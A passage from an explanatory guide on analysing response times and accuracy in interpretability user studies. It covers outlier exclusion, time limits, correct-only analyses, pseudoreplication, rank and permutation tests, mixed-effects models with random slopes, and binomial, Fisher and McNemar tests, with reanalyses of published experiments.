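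The choice matters most for interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. Lo and Andrews give an example in which a hint cuts younger adults' times from 700 to 600 milliseconds and older adults' from 910 to 780. The hint helps older adults more in milliseconds (130 against 100), but the interaction disappears in logarithms because both groups improve equally. Transforming the times can also make an interaction appear. In three word-recognition experiments, blurring the words and using rarer words each slowed people down, and the two effects added up in milliseconds. A later reanalysis using inverse times found a significant interaction in all three.

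Jaeger draws nearly the opposite conclusion and distrusts interactions found in raw times. Times have a lower limit, so effects tend to be larger wherever people are slower, and an interaction can arise for that reason alone. Lo and Andrews think researchers should choose the scale based on theory. Milliseconds are the natural scale if a task consists of separate mental steps whose durations add up, while a logarithmic scale is natural if older people are slower at everything by the same proportion.

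Interpretability studies rarely have a theory precise enough to determine whether response times should be compared in seconds or in percentages. Suppose novices have median times of 40 seconds with a tree and 50 with a linear model, and experts have medians of 20 and 25. The linear model adds 10 seconds for novices and 5 for experts, but 25% for both, so a claim that linear models are especially hard for novices would be true in seconds and false in percentages. Such a claim is much safer if it holds on both scales. It always does when the order reverses, for example if novices are faster with the tree and experts with the linear model, because taking logarithms or applying a similar transformation can't change which of two medians is larger.

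### Rules for removing slow answers

Researchers exclude very fast answers because they are probably guesses, and very slow ones because the person was probably doing something else. The usual exclusion rules give quite different results on the ten invented times.

| Rule | Tree mean | Linear model mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep everything | 48.0 | 40.0 |
| Drop times over 2 standard deviations from the mean | 48.0 | 40.0 |
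| Drop times over 60 seconds | 27.8 | 40.0 |
| Count times over 60 seconds as 60 | 34.2 | 40.0 |
| Drop times over 2.5 MADs from the median | 27.8 | 35.5 |

The standard-deviation rule removes nothing, because the 129-second answer itself inflates the standard deviation. In a sample of $n$ values, no value can be more than $(n-1)/\sqrt{n}$ standard deviations from the mean. This limit is 1.8 for 5 values and 2.5 for 8, so a rule of 3 standard deviations can never exclude any of one person's eight answers.

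The MAD, or median absolute deviation, is the median distance from the median, multiplied by 1.48 to make it comparable to a standard deviation. A single slow answer barely affects it. A cutoff based on it removes the 129-second answer, but also the 58-second answer for the linear model, which looks like ordinary slow work.

With real data, nobody knows which slow answers came from distraction. *Estimating the proportions and latencies of reaction time outliers* concludes that distracted and genuine response times overlap, so every cut-off misclassifies some of them. A cut-off of 2.5 standard deviations would discard about 3% of a typical skewed distribution that contained no outliers. The study also found that slow outliers are rare, which favours loose cut-offs.

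If one model is slower, more of its genuine answers exceed a fixed limit such as 60 seconds, and removing them makes the difference between models look smaller than it is. According to the University of Giessen's *RT Workshop*, fixed limits can also create interactions this way. Miller (1991), in *Reaction Time Analysis with Outlier Exclusion*, showed that rules based on standard deviations make the mean of skewed times too low, and that this bias grows with the number of trials, so a condition with more answers looks faster than it is.

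### What simulations say about these rules

Berger and Kiefer simulated pairs of conditions, replaced some of the response times with outliers and applied ten methods for handling them. They then counted how often a test found a difference and compared this with the count before they added the outliers. Rules based on standard deviations came close to the original count. Keeping all the outliers did worst, and some other methods produced many false positives.

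Bognar, Varga and colleagues (2025), in *Multiverse simulation to explore the impact of analytical choices*, report less reassuring results. They simulated 20,000 data sets from a task in which people respond to a target and ignore distractors, and analysed each with ten exclusion rules and five tests. The analyses tested for a small interaction, present in half of the data sets. Only results in the predicted direction counted, so the false positive rate should have been about 2.5%. The figures given here are averages over the five tests, for the version of the task with the larger effect.

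| Exclusion rule | False positives | True effects found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 5% | 71% |
| 3 standard deviations | 8% | 83% |
| 2 MADs | 15% | 89% |

With stricter exclusion rules, the tests detected more true effects but also produced more false positives. The false-positive rate stayed at about 2.6% for an analysis that first averaged each person's times in each condition, but mixed-effects models averaged 9% on raw times and 12% on log times. Without any exclusions, the rates for the mixed-effects models were about 3% on raw times and 7% on log times. The 7% rate is probably partly due to the scale problem again, because the simulation removed the interaction in milliseconds, and two effects that add up in milliseconds interact on a log scale.

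Each analysis in those simulations followed one fixed rule, but choosing among rules after seeing the results is a separate problem. In *Flexibility in reaction time analysis*, Morís Fernández and Vadillo (2020) took real response times and randomly split each person's trials into two fake conditions, so any significant difference was a false positive. They combined three scales (raw, log and inverse), four exclusion rules and two averages into 24 ways of preparing the data. Each way alone gave 5% false positives. A researcher willing to report either the mean or the median, whichever was significant, would reach 8%, and one willing to use any of the 24 would reach 16 or 17%. An honest researcher could do this, because all 24 are defensible and trying several can feel like careful work.

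Researchers can prevent this by preregistering the rule, or publishing it before they see the data. Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026), in *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, preregistered two experiments but forgot to include their exclusion rule. Participants read a colour-coded chart and judged which side showed larger values, and about half of them also had to monitor phone messages. In the first experiment, the researchers dropped responses whose log time was more than 3 standard deviations from that person's mean, which removed 109 of 13,360 trials. They disclosed the omission and published the analysis both ways. The main response-time interaction, in which distraction increased the delay from an unexpected legend layout, had a p-value of 0.031 with the exclusions and 0.038 without.

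The exclusions therefore didn't create this result. A greater reason for caution is that Kim and colleagues didn't predict it. Their pilot study had led them to expect the interaction in accuracy, not response times.

### Time limits

A time limit prevents very long response times, but it leaves the slowest answers missing from the data. In *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026) had 12 people answer quiz questions using AI-written text that contained some false or unsupported statements. The text had no highlighting, highlighting in one colour, different colours for different kinds of error, or different colours plus written explanations. People had five minutes for each text and ran out of time on 105 of 960 trials.

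Dropping the trials that timed out at 300 seconds would have excluded the slowest responses, and recording them as 300 seconds would have understated how long they needed. Kamei and colleagues first modelled whether a trial timed out, using all 960 trials, and then modelled the log time of the 855 completed trials. The risk of a timeout did not differ clearly between the displays (p = 0.39). Completed trials took about 11% longer with several colours than with one, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 19%.

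The arithmetic means of the completed trials, 153.2 and 161.5 seconds, differ by only 5%. The 11% difference comes from comparing times on a log scale and adjusting for the person, the text and the order of the displays, so both figures can be right.

Both figures also leave out the timeouts, which occurred on 9.2% of trials with one colour and 13.3% with several. Counting every timeout as 300 seconds, the least it could have taken, widens the gap between the means from about 8 seconds to about 13. The two parts of a two-part analysis therefore have to be read together, because a display that pushed its slowest answers past the limit would have more timeouts but a faster average among the remaining trials. The median of all trials, timeouts included, avoids this problem as long as fewer than half of them time out, because it doesn't depend on how long those trials would have taken.

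A tight time limit can make an effect show up in missed trials instead of response times. In their second experiment, Kim and colleagues gave people 1.75 seconds per chart and predicted a particular interaction in both measures. The interaction was significant in missed trials (p = 0.039) but not in response times (p = 0.18), so they would not have detected it if they had analysed only the answers that arrived in time.

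### Keeping only the correct answers

Many studies, including both experiments by Kim and colleagues, analyse response times for correct answers only. A wrong answer may be a guess, and its response time is then a poor measure of how long people need to follow the model. But when a model is harder to follow, fewer correct answers remain to analyse, and they come from easier questions and more able people.

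Suppose a quiz has eight easy and eight hard questions. With a tree, people take 20 seconds on the easy ones and 60 on the hard ones, and get them all right, for a mean of 40. A linear model slows everyone by 5 seconds on every question, and people get only two of the hard ones right. The mean for its correct answers is

$$\frac{8 \times 25 + 2 \times 65}{10} = 33 \text{ seconds}$$

People take longer on every question with the linear model, but their average time looks 7 seconds shorter. A mixed-effects model that accounts for each question's difficulty would correct most of this distortion, but it can't recover the times of people who never got the hard questions right.

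Analysing only correct answers can discard many responses, and more from some conditions than others. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, 100 people used four kinds of explanation to work out which of four goals a game-playing agent was pursuing. Keeping only correct answers would leave 213 of 400 for one explanation and 91 of 400 for another. With such unequal counts, medians and trimmed means also make the condition with fewer answers look slower, a bias Miller described.

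Restricting the average to correct responses doesn't remove guesses either. Random choice among four goals would give about 100 correct answers out of 400, so most or all of those 91 could be luck. The neural-network questions in the 2019 study by Slack and colleagues had two possible answers, and people got 499 of 930 right. If everyone either knew the answer or guessed at random, people knew the answer in 68 of the 930 cases, and 431 of the 499 correct answers were lucky guesses. The average response time for those 499 answers would mostly measure how fast people guess.

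Correct answers are not reliably faster or slower than wrong ones. In the study of game-playing agents, correct answers took significantly longer for one of the four explanations (p = 0.029), and the other three showed no significant difference. It is better to report the times of all answers alongside those of the correct ones, and to explain any disagreement between the two.

### Removing people

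Online studies also exclude all responses from participants who seem careless. This is safe when the condition could not have affected the criterion for exclusion. The study of game-playing agents, for example, removed people who failed both introductory questions, which they answered before seeing any explanation.

Kim and colleagues excluded anyone with fewer than 50 correct answers out of 80 in their first experiment, a rule they had preregistered. It removed 6 of the 90 people who only read charts and 22 of the 105 who also monitored messages. Some of those 22 were probably trying hard and could not manage both tasks. The remaining groups are not comparable, because one lost far more of its lowest scorers. As a result, the study probably understates how much distraction harms accuracy. Preregistering a rule prevents researchers from choosing it to suit the results, but it doesn't prevent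 this kind of bias.

Mutahar and Miller excluded incomplete responses and everyone who took less than 10 minutes over a survey that usually took about 30, which reduced 102 participants to 70. Ten minutes may well be too short to answer the survey carefully. But time was also one of their outcomes, so if one explanation lets some people finish quickly, the rule removes the people who show that effect. Each group lost 16 people, which is mildly reassuring, though the kinds of people excluded may still have differed between groups.

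Participants who get their answers from an AI tool would be harder to detect. Their recorded time would cover copying the question and waiting for a reply, and it could easily fall in the normal range. Berger and Kiefer point out that rules based on upper and lower limits can't detect times that come from a different process but lie inside the distribution. The answers may also be correct, in which case accuracy thresholds wouldn't exclude them. If the tool took equally long for every model type, these participants would dilute a real difference between models. They could also create a false difference if one model were slower to copy into the tool. Recording when people leave the page would catch some of these participants, but not those who use a second device.

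## Choosing a test for response times

In the 2018 crowd pilot, 57 people each answered 16 questions about a decision tree, which gave 912 response times. A slow reader's 16 times are all long for the same reason, so the 912 times are not independent. Researchers therefore have to choose the unit of analysis before they choose a test. The unit of analysis is what the test counts as one independent observation, which can be a participant, an item or a trial.

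### Counting the same people many times

Pseudoreplication means treating repeated measurements of the same person as if they came from different people. Lazic, Mellor and colleagues (2020) report in *A Bayesian predictive approach for dealing with pseudoreplication* that more than half of published experiments in some fields of biology involve pseudoreplication.

*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* gives an extreme example in which researchers measure two rats ten times each and test whether the rats come from a population with a mean of 50. If they treat the 20 measurements as independent, the p-value is 0.00000027 and the 95% interval for the mean is 32.9 to 40.2. If they treat each rat as one observation, the p-value is 0.287 and the interval is −46 to 119. The second interval is much wider because two rats provide very little information about rats in general,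 even when ten measurements describe each one precisely.

The design effect measures how much this matters when each person sees only one condition:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (k-1)\rho$$

Here $k$ is the number of trials per person and $\rho$ is the correlation between two response times from the same person. This correlation is $\rho = \sigma_P^2/(\sigma_P^2 + \sigma_E^2)$, where $\sigma_P^2$ and $\sigma_E^2$ are the earlier variances for people and noise. In the word-recognition data of Brysbaert and Stevens, $\rho$ is 0.31.

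With 16 trials per person and $\rho = 0.3$, the design effect is 5.5, so the 912 trials carry about as much information as 166 independent ones. At this correlation, 57 people can't provide more information than 57/0.3 = 190 independent trials, however many questions they answer.

The true standard error is √5.5, or about 2.3, times the one calculated by treating the 912 trials as independent. A test that uses the smaller figure requires a difference of 1.96 of those standard errors, which is only 0.84 true standard errors. If there were no true difference between the models, chance would produce a "significant" result about 40% of the time, instead of 5%.

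In a within-subjects design, general speed cancels, so what matters is not $\rho$ but $\tau_P$, the spread in how much the condition affects each person. Suppose an analysis removes each person's general speed and then treats all trials as independent. Leaving items aside, the true variance of the difference is larger than the calculated one by a factor of

$$1 + \frac{k\,\tau_P^2}{2\sigma_E^2}$$

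where $k$ is now the number of trials per person in each condition. In the word-recognition experiment, the factor is only 1.13 even with 210 trials per condition. In the invented 40-second task from earlier, where $\tau_P$ is 4 seconds and $\sigma_E$ is 12, the factor is 1.4 with 8 trials and 3.2 with 40.

### t-tests on participant averages

The simplest solution is to calculate one average per person and test those averages. In a between-subjects study, Welch's t-test divides the difference between the two group means by its standard error:

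$$t = \frac{\bar{x}_1 - \bar{x}_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1 + s_2^2/n_2}}$$

It tests whether the two populations have the same mean. For the crowd pilot, $t$ is 0.68/3.8, or 0.18, and the p-value is 0.86.

The older Student's t-test also assumes that both groups have the same spread. In the pilot, the larger group had the larger spread (about 17 seconds against 11), so Student's test gives a standard error of 4.0 seconds instead of 3.8, which makes it slightly too conservative. If the smaller group had had the larger spread, Student's standard error would have been too small, and the test would have produced too many false positives.

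Delacre, Lakens and Leys (2017), in *Why Psychologists Should by Default Use Welch’s t-test Instead of Student’s t-test*, recommend Welch's t-test as the default because it loses little when the spreads are equal. They advise against first testing for equal spreads and choosing a t-test based on the result.

de Winter (2025), in *Supplementary data for the paper "Why psychologists should not default to Welch's t-test"*, found that Welch's test produces too many false positives when the data are skewed and the groups differ in size. Both conditions are common in timed studies, because response times are skewed and exclusions often leave unequal groups. Researchers can reduce the skew by averaging log times, and can avoid unequal groups by recruiting until both have the same number of usable participants.

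de Winter suggests comparing whole distributions with the Anderson–Darling test as an alternative. But that test could be significant because one model produces more variable times, even if they are no longer on average, so it doesn't show which model is easier.

In a within-subjects study, the paired t-test uses each person's difference between conditions. For the six invented participants, the mean difference of 9 seconds is 4.05 standard errors, which gives a p-value of 0.010. The spread of the differences includes both noise and participant-by-condition variation, so researchers don't need to estimate them separately. The test assumes that the differences roughly follow a bell curve. It doesn't account for variation between items, so its result applies only to new people answering the same questions.

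### Rank tests do not compare medians

The Mann–Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, replaces the response times of two separate groups with their ranks, so extreme times have little influence. In the earlier example with ten people, the 129-second answer would have the same rank if it had taken 59 seconds.

The test is based on how often a randomly chosen person from one group is faster than one from the other. The ten people form 25 pairs with one person from each group, and the person with the tree is faster in 17 of them, or 68%. If the model type made no difference, we would expect 50%. The p-value is 0.42, so five people per group are too few to establish a difference of this size.

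This test compares medians only if one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, but researchers often report medians alongside it as if it always compared them. Karch notes that psychologists usually present it as a test of equal medians or of identical distributions, and argues that they often apply it in a flawed way. Suppose five people take 10, 11, 40, 41 and 42 seconds with one model, and five others take 20, 21, 30, 50 and 51 seconds with another. The median time is higher with the first model (40 seconds against 30), but the person using the first model is faster in 16 of the 25 possible pairs.

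Comparing three or more models this way can produce a circular ranking. If the times are 20, 40 and 90 seconds for model A, 10, 60 and 80 for B, and 30, 50 and 70 for C, then A is usually slower than B, B is usually slower than C, and C is usually slower than A.

*Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* used the Mann–Whitney test on clinicians' decision times. When the tool gave an explanation, decisions that agreed with its recommendation took a median of 38 seconds and those that went against it took 84 seconds (p < 0.001). The paper also reports a probability of 0.754 that a randomly chosen decision of one kind took longer than one of the other. This is the quantity the test examines, and it is more informative than the p-value. The p-value probably overstates the evidence, because each clinician decided several cases and the test treats every decision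 time as independent.

The usual rank test for paired data is the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks people's differences by absolute size. It assumes that the differences are symmetric around their centre.

### Permutation tests and the smallest possible p-value

The earlier p-value of 0.031 for six participants came from a permutation test, which compares the data with every rearrangement that would be equally likely if the condition made no difference. The test doesn't assume that the data follow a bell curve. If researchers randomised which condition each person saw first, the p-value is exact for the hypothesis that the model type affected nobody's times.

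With $n$ people, there are $2^n$ possible patterns of who was faster with which model. In the two most extreme patterns, everyone is faster with the same model, so the two-sided p-value can't be smaller than $2/2^n$.

| Participants | Smallest possible p-value |
| --- | --- |
| 5 | 2/32 = 0.063 |
| 6 | 2/64 = 0.031 |
| 7 | 2/128 = 0.016 |
| 9 | 2/512 = 0.004 |

With five participants, the result can't be significant at 0.05 even if all five are ten times faster with the tree. Seven participants, the number in one of the 2018 laboratory searches, are enough for a single comparison but not for several. The Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests to keep the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. With four tests the threshold is 0.0125, and seven participants can't produce a p-value that low. The signed-rank test has the same limits.

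A paired t-test can produce smaller p-values than a permutation test, but only because it assumes that the differences follow a bell curve. For the six invented participants, it gave 0.010, below the minimum of 0.031 possible with a permutation test.

Asking each person more questions doesn't lower the minimum p-value, because each person still contributes one sign. If researchers randomised the condition separately for every question, they could rearrange individual trials and get much smaller p-values. That would test whether the model type affected these people on these questions, but would provide little evidence about anyone else.

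### A mixed-effects model for response times

A mixed-effects model uses every trial instead of one average per person. For log times in a within-subjects study with the same items in both conditions, it can be written as

$$\ln T_{pi} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_{pi} + P_{0p} + I_{0i} + (P_{1p} + I_{1i})\,x_{pi} + \varepsilon_{pi}$$

$T_{pi}$ is the time participant $p$ takes on item $i$, and $x_{pi}$ is −½ for the tree and ½ for the linear model. $\beta_0$ is the average log time, and $\beta_1$ is the average effect of the model type on log time. If $\beta_1$ is 0.20, participants take $e^{0.20}$, or about 1.22, times as long with the linear model as with the tree.

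The terms $P_{0p}$ and $I_{0i}$ are **random intercepts**, which allow each person to be generally fast or slow and each item generally easy or hard. The terms $P_{1p}$ and $I_{1i}$ are **random slopes**, which allow the effect of the model type to differ between people and between items. Someone with $P_{1p} = 0.10$ has a total effect of 0.30, so the linear model slows that person by 35% instead of 22%. The final term, $\varepsilon_{pi}$, is the noise on a single trial.

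The software doesn't treat each person's intercept and slope as separate unknowns. It assumes that they come from bell curves and estimates their spreads, along with the correlation between a person's speed and the size of their effect. The five standard deviations are $\sigma_P$, $\sigma_I$, $\tau_P$, $\tau_I$ and $\sigma_E$ from earlier, now on a log scale. In lme4, a widely used package for the programming language R, the formula is

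`log(time) ~ condition + (condition | participant) + (condition | item)`

The study design determines which random slopes the analysis can include. If each participant sees only one model type, the data can't show how much the effect varies between participants, so the analysis can include a participant intercept but not a participant slope. It can still include an item slope if every item appears with both model types. *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) recommends a participant slope whenever each participant has more than one trial in each condition, and an item slope whenever each item does.

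In a balanced within-subjects study whose items don't vary, the model with a participant slope gives essentially the same answer as a paired t-test. The extra complexity is useful when items vary, when some trials are missing, or when the analysis includes other variables such as question type.

### The dispute over random slopes

Barr and colleagues argue that tests of a planned hypothesis should include every random slope the design allows. They simulated experiments in which 24 people answered 12 or 24 items. The items appeared in both conditions, and there was no true average difference between the conditions. The table shows how often each analysis gave a significant result at the 0.05 level.

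| Analysis | 12 items | 24 items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mixed model, intercepts only | 44% | 50% |
| Participant averages | 18% | 14% |
| Mixed model, all slopes | 6% | 6% |

A mixed-effects model without random slopes did much worse than averaging each person's times. It accounted for differences in people's overall speed, but treated differences in how they reacted to the condition as noise that would average out over trials. Adding more items made the problem worse.

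These false-positive rates depend on the simulated data. Barr and colleagues drew the slope variances from the same range as the noise variance, so the two were equal on average. In the data Brysbaert and Stevens analysed, the noise variance was about 800 times the variance of the participant slopes, so leaving out the slopes would have done little harm. Slopes probably matter more in interpretability studies, where people can follow a model in different ways, though few of these studies report them.

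*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) objects that unnecessary slopes make true effects harder to find. Its simulations used 50 people and 20 items, with a true effect of 25 milliseconds and no slope variation. The model with all slopes detected the effect 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the model with intercepts only. When there was no true effect, the false-positive rate was 3.0% with all slopes and 5.1% with intercepts only, so the larger model was more conservative than necessary.

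They recommend starting with the full model and removing random terms until a further removal would make the fit significantly worse. They test each removal at a threshold of 0.2, because the usual 0.05 would discard too many terms that matter. In their simulations, the selected model detected more true effects when slopes were small, with a false-positive rate similar to that of the full model. The relative gain was larger with 30 people and 10 items.

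The weakness of this approach, as Barr and colleagues point out, is that small studies often can't detect slopes that exist. If the data can't show whether people differ in their reactions, a selection procedure will often remove the slope even when they do. Including an unneeded slope causes at most a moderate loss of power, but omitting a needed one can make the false-positive rate several times too high. A small study that tests one planned comparison should therefore usually keep the slopes for that comparison. Matuschek and colleagues say they are "not proposing a new dogma" and ask researchers to publish their data and code so that readers can try other models.

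Sometimes the software can't fit the full model, and researchers have to simplify it. In simulations by Barr's team, dropping the correlations between intercepts and slopes did almost no harm. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning run in many laboratories, fixed the order of simplifications in advance. The researchers would first remove slopes for interactions, then slopes for laboratories, then slopes for participants, and finally the intercepts. Fixing the order prevents anyone from choosing the simplification that makes the main result significant.

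### Corrections for small samples

A mixed-effects model produces an estimate and a standard error, but converting their ratio into a p-value is difficult in small samples. Some software compares the ratio with a normal distribution, as if the study were large. With six participants, an effect of 2.2 standard errors then has a p-value of 0.028. A t-distribution with 5 degrees of freedom, which a paired t-test would use, gives 0.079.

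The degrees of freedom describe how much independent information went into estimating the standard error. A mixed-effects model has no single correct number, because part of the uncertainty may come from six participants, part from eight items and part from hundreds of trials. The Satterthwaite method estimates a number from the size of each part. The Kenward–Roger method does the same and also increases the standard error to allow for uncertainty in the estimated variances.

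In simulations by Barr and colleagues with 24 participants and 12 items, the full model had a false-positive rate of 7.2% using the normal distribution and 5.9% using a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how well the model fits with and without the condition. When each item appeared in only one condition, the rates were 8.6% and 7.0%. These errors are small compared with the effect of omitting slopes, but they all make results look more certain than they are. Some interpretability studies have fewer than 24 participants.

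### The decision-set experiments of 2019

Lage and colleagues' experiments on decision sets show how much these choices matter in a fairly large study. The researchers recruited 900 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, 150 for each of six experiments. They kept the 367 who passed a set of practice questions and never spent more than five minutes on one question. Participants used rules to recommend recipes or medicines for aliens, a setting that prevented them from relying on what they already knew.

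Two of the experiments, one with recipes and one with medicines, varied the number of new concepts in the rules. A concept is a combination of inputs, such as "windy or laughing", that the rules use more than once. Each decision set had one, three or five concepts. The concepts were either explicit, with a name and a definition, or implicit, with the combination written out each time. Participants answered 18 questions, one for each combination of number of concepts, form (explicit or implicit) and task.

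The researchers analysed correct answers only. They subtracted each participant's mean from that person's times and fitted an ordinary linear regression with terms for the number of concepts, their form and the type of task. Each additional concept added 6.04 seconds in the medicine experiment (55 people) and 5.88 seconds in the recipe experiment (62 people). The p-values, about 8 × 10⁻¹¹ and 4 × 10⁻¹⁷, imply standard errors of about 0.9 and 0.7 seconds, which give 95% intervals of roughly 4.2 to 7.8 and 4.5 to 7.2 seconds.

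Subtracting each participant's mean removes differences in general speed, much as a random intercept does. It also uses one degree of freedom per person, which the regression doesn't count, but with 18 trials each this makes the standard errors only about 3% too small. Leaving out wrong answers may cause a larger error. If someone answers mostly the easy questions correctly, subtracting their mean time on those questions also removes part of the effect of the concepts and makes the estimate too small.

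The regression doesn't allow for people reacting differently to extra concepts. We can estimate how much this matters by adding $\tau_P^2/n$ to the variance of the estimate, where $\tau_P$ is the standard deviation of the effect between people. Suppose $\tau_P$ is 6 seconds per concept, as large as the effect. In the medicine experiment, the standard error would rise from 0.9 to 1.2 seconds, and the estimate would still be about five standard errors from zero. $\tau_P$ would have to exceed 20 seconds per concept to make the result non-significant, so this omission probably doesn't threaten the main finding.

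Differences between the decision sets are a more serious problem. According to the conference version of the work, *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), the researchers made one decision set by hand for each combination of levels and used it for all three tasks, after shuffling the terms. The result for concepts therefore depends on six decision sets, two for each number of concepts. If some sets are harder than others for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $\omega$ seconds, this adds $(\omega/4)^2$ to the squared standard error. With an $\omega$ of 5, the standard error would be about 1.5 seconds and the effect would still be significant. With an $\omega$ of 10, the standard error would be about 2.7 seconds, with only about four degrees of freedom, and the interval would include zero.

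The close agreement between the two experiments doesn't rule this out. Lage and colleagues gave the decision sets identical logical structures in both domains, so an unusually awkward structure would slow people down in both. The agreement is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on which people took part. Extra concepts very likely do take time, because participants had to work through every concept to reach the answer, but the estimate of 6 seconds per concept is less certain than the tiny p-values make it seem.

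People were faster when concepts were implicit, by 13.0 seconds in one domain and 7.9 in the other, although the researchers had expected the opposite. This result compares three decision sets with three others. An $\omega$ of 10 seconds would add about 8 seconds to the standard error, about as much as the smaller effect. The researchers suggested follow-up experiments, which would need several decision sets of each kind.

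They also ranked the types of complexity by effect, with new concepts having the largest, then the size of the decision set, then repeated terms. However, the effects came from separate experiments, which the researchers posted one after another without randomly assigning people among them. They defended this by saying they made no direct comparisons between experiments, but the ranking is one. An additional concept added 4.1 seconds more than an additional repetition in the medicine domain (standard error about 1.9) and 5.0 seconds more in the recipe domain (standard error about 1.4). These figures support the ranking, although one concept and one repetition are not equal amounts of complexity.

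The paper also appears to swap its two domains. According to the text, the number of lines and the number of output terms had significant effects only in the recipe domain. But in the table, only the p-values for medicines (0.00001 and 0.00007) are below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.00076 for 66 tests. The p-values for recipes are 0.003 and 0.038. Several other statements about the domains are reversed in the same way, so either the text or the table probably has the wrong labels. This doesn't affect the result for concepts, which was almost the same in both domains.

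### A mixed-effects analysis from 2026

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, published in July 2026, fitted mixed-effects models to log times instead of centring the times by participant. Its 86 participants judged whether assertions, short statements that check a program's output, correctly described what a function did. The analysis used lme4 and lmerTest, and lmerTest calculates p-values with the Satterthwaite method by default.

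The materials were also much more varied than six decision sets. The researchers used 26 functions, each with one correct and one incorrect assertion. They showed each assertion in five versions, one without a comment and four with different kinds of comment, for a total of 260 stimuli. An unusual function therefore has much less influence on the overall result. But the 719 usable answers average fewer than three per stimulus, which is too few to measure how hard each one is. If the model treated the 260 stimuli as unrelated, it also did not account for each function being shared by ten of them.

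People who correctly rejected an incorrect assertion took 123.0 seconds on average, while those who wrongly accepted one took 97.1. For correct assertions, the times were similar whether people judged them rightly or wrongly (103.4 and 108.4 seconds). The interaction between whether the assertion was correct and whether people judged it correctly had a p-value of 0.002. The random effects account for differences in speed between people and between stimuli, but whether people answered correctly was not randomized. Spending longer may help people find errors, or people who suspect an error may spend longer confirming it. The think-aloud sessions provide some evidence for the second explanation, because participants often worked through a failing example after they had begun to doubt an assertion.

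The paper does not mention random slopes, but its accuracy results suggest that they are needed. For one function, 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion and only 10% caught the incorrect one. For another, the figures were 18% and 82%, so the effect of correctness was reversed. The effect of correctness on response times may also vary between functions. If it does, and the model has only random intercepts, the p-value of 0.002 is too small. The analysis scripts are public, so others can check this by adding a random slope for correctness by function.

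## Testing accuracy, and reading it together with speed

Answers to simulation questions, unlike response times, are usually just right or wrong, so tests of accuracy work by counting them. The tests need no assumptions about skew or slow outliers, but each answer provides little information, and people can get many answers right by guessing.

### What guessing would achieve

The binomial test compares the number of correct answers with the number that guessing would produce. If each of $n$ independent answers has a probability $g$ of being right by chance, the probability of exactly $k$ correct answers is

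$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k} g^k (1-g)^{n-k}$$

The p-value is the sum of these probabilities over all results at least as extreme as the observed one. Someone who gets seven of eight yes-or-no questions right has a two-sided p-value of 18/256, or 0.070, so only a perfect score would be significant. With 30 questions, 21 correct answers are enough (p = 0.043).

The chance level depends on the number of options. In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, a study of game-playing agents, each participant answered four questions about each kind of explanation, with four goals to choose from. The last row of the table shows the results expected if everyone guessed.

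| Explanation | Correct answers of 400 | People with at least 1 right | People with at least 3 right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video of similar training moments | 213 | 91 | 44 |
| Summary of expected rewards | 140 | 87 | 9 |
| Description of the next action | 115 | 72 | 8 |
| Image with important areas highlighted | 91 | 67 | 5 |
| Guessing | 100 | 68 | 5 |

If the 400 answers were independent, the p-values would be far below 0.001 for the videos and the reward summaries, about 0.1 for the action descriptions and about 0.3 for the images. The counts per person, which don't depend on that assumption, show that with the reward summaries most people got one question right but hardly anyone got three. Accuracy was about 50% when the agent's goal was to lose a life, the only goal with negative rewards, and about 30% for the other three goals. Overall accuracy can therefore be clearly above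 chance because of one easy kind of question.

People also favor some answers when they guess. For the action descriptions, participants chose "survive" 144 times, although it was correct only 100 times. Someone who picked it 36% of the time without looking at the explanation would get 36% of the survival questions right, so the 46.5% score on those questions is less impressive than a comparison with 25% suggests. Each goal was correct equally often, so such preferences cannot raise the expected overall score above 25%.

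### Separate groups and repeated participants

Fisher's exact test compares the share of correct answers in two separate groups. Suppose 9 of 10 people answer a question about a tree correctly, and 4 of 10 other people answer it correctly about a linear model. The test takes the total of 13 correct answers as fixed and calculates how often randomly dividing the 20 people into two groups of ten would produce a gap at least this large. The p-value is 0.057, so even a difference between 90% and 40% is not significant at the 0.05 level with ten people per group.

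If the same ten people answer both questions, the right choice is McNemar's test. It ignores people who got both right or both wrong, because they don't favour either model. Let $b$ be the number who were right only with the tree and $c$ the number who were right only with the linear model. If the models are equally easy, each of these people is equally likely to fall in either group, and the test statistic is

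$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}$$

In a large sample, a value above 3.84 is significant at 0.05. In a small sample, researchers can apply the binomial test to $b$ and $c$. With 9 and 4 correct answers, $b - c$ must be 5, but the totals don't determine $b + c$. If everyone who answered correctly with the linear model also did so with the tree, $b$ is 5 and $c$ is 0, and the exact p-value is 0.063. If one person answered correctly only with the linear model, $b$ is 6 and $c$ is 1, and the p-value is 0.125.

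Exact tests are conservative because small counts allow only a few possible p-values. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the mid-p version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. In the study they use as an example, 2 of 21 children had overreactive airways before a stem cell transplant and 8 had them afterwards. Seven children had developed the condition and one no longer had it, which gives an exact p-value of 0.070 and a mid-p value of 0.039.

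Across 9,595 scenarios with no true difference, the exact test produced false positives about 2% of the time on average, below the intended 5%. The mid-p version averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. It also needed fewer people to detect a difference of 25 percentage points with 80% power, averaging 43 pairs compared with 49 for the exact test. *TRIAGE* (2026), a guide to assessing clinical AI models, also notes a preference for the mid-p version in small and moderate samples. Fisher's test has a mid-p version too, which would lower the p-value in the invented example from 0.057 to 0.030. Researchers should choose between the versions before seeing the data, because the choice can determine whether a small study's result is significant.

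### The study with 930 participants and three models

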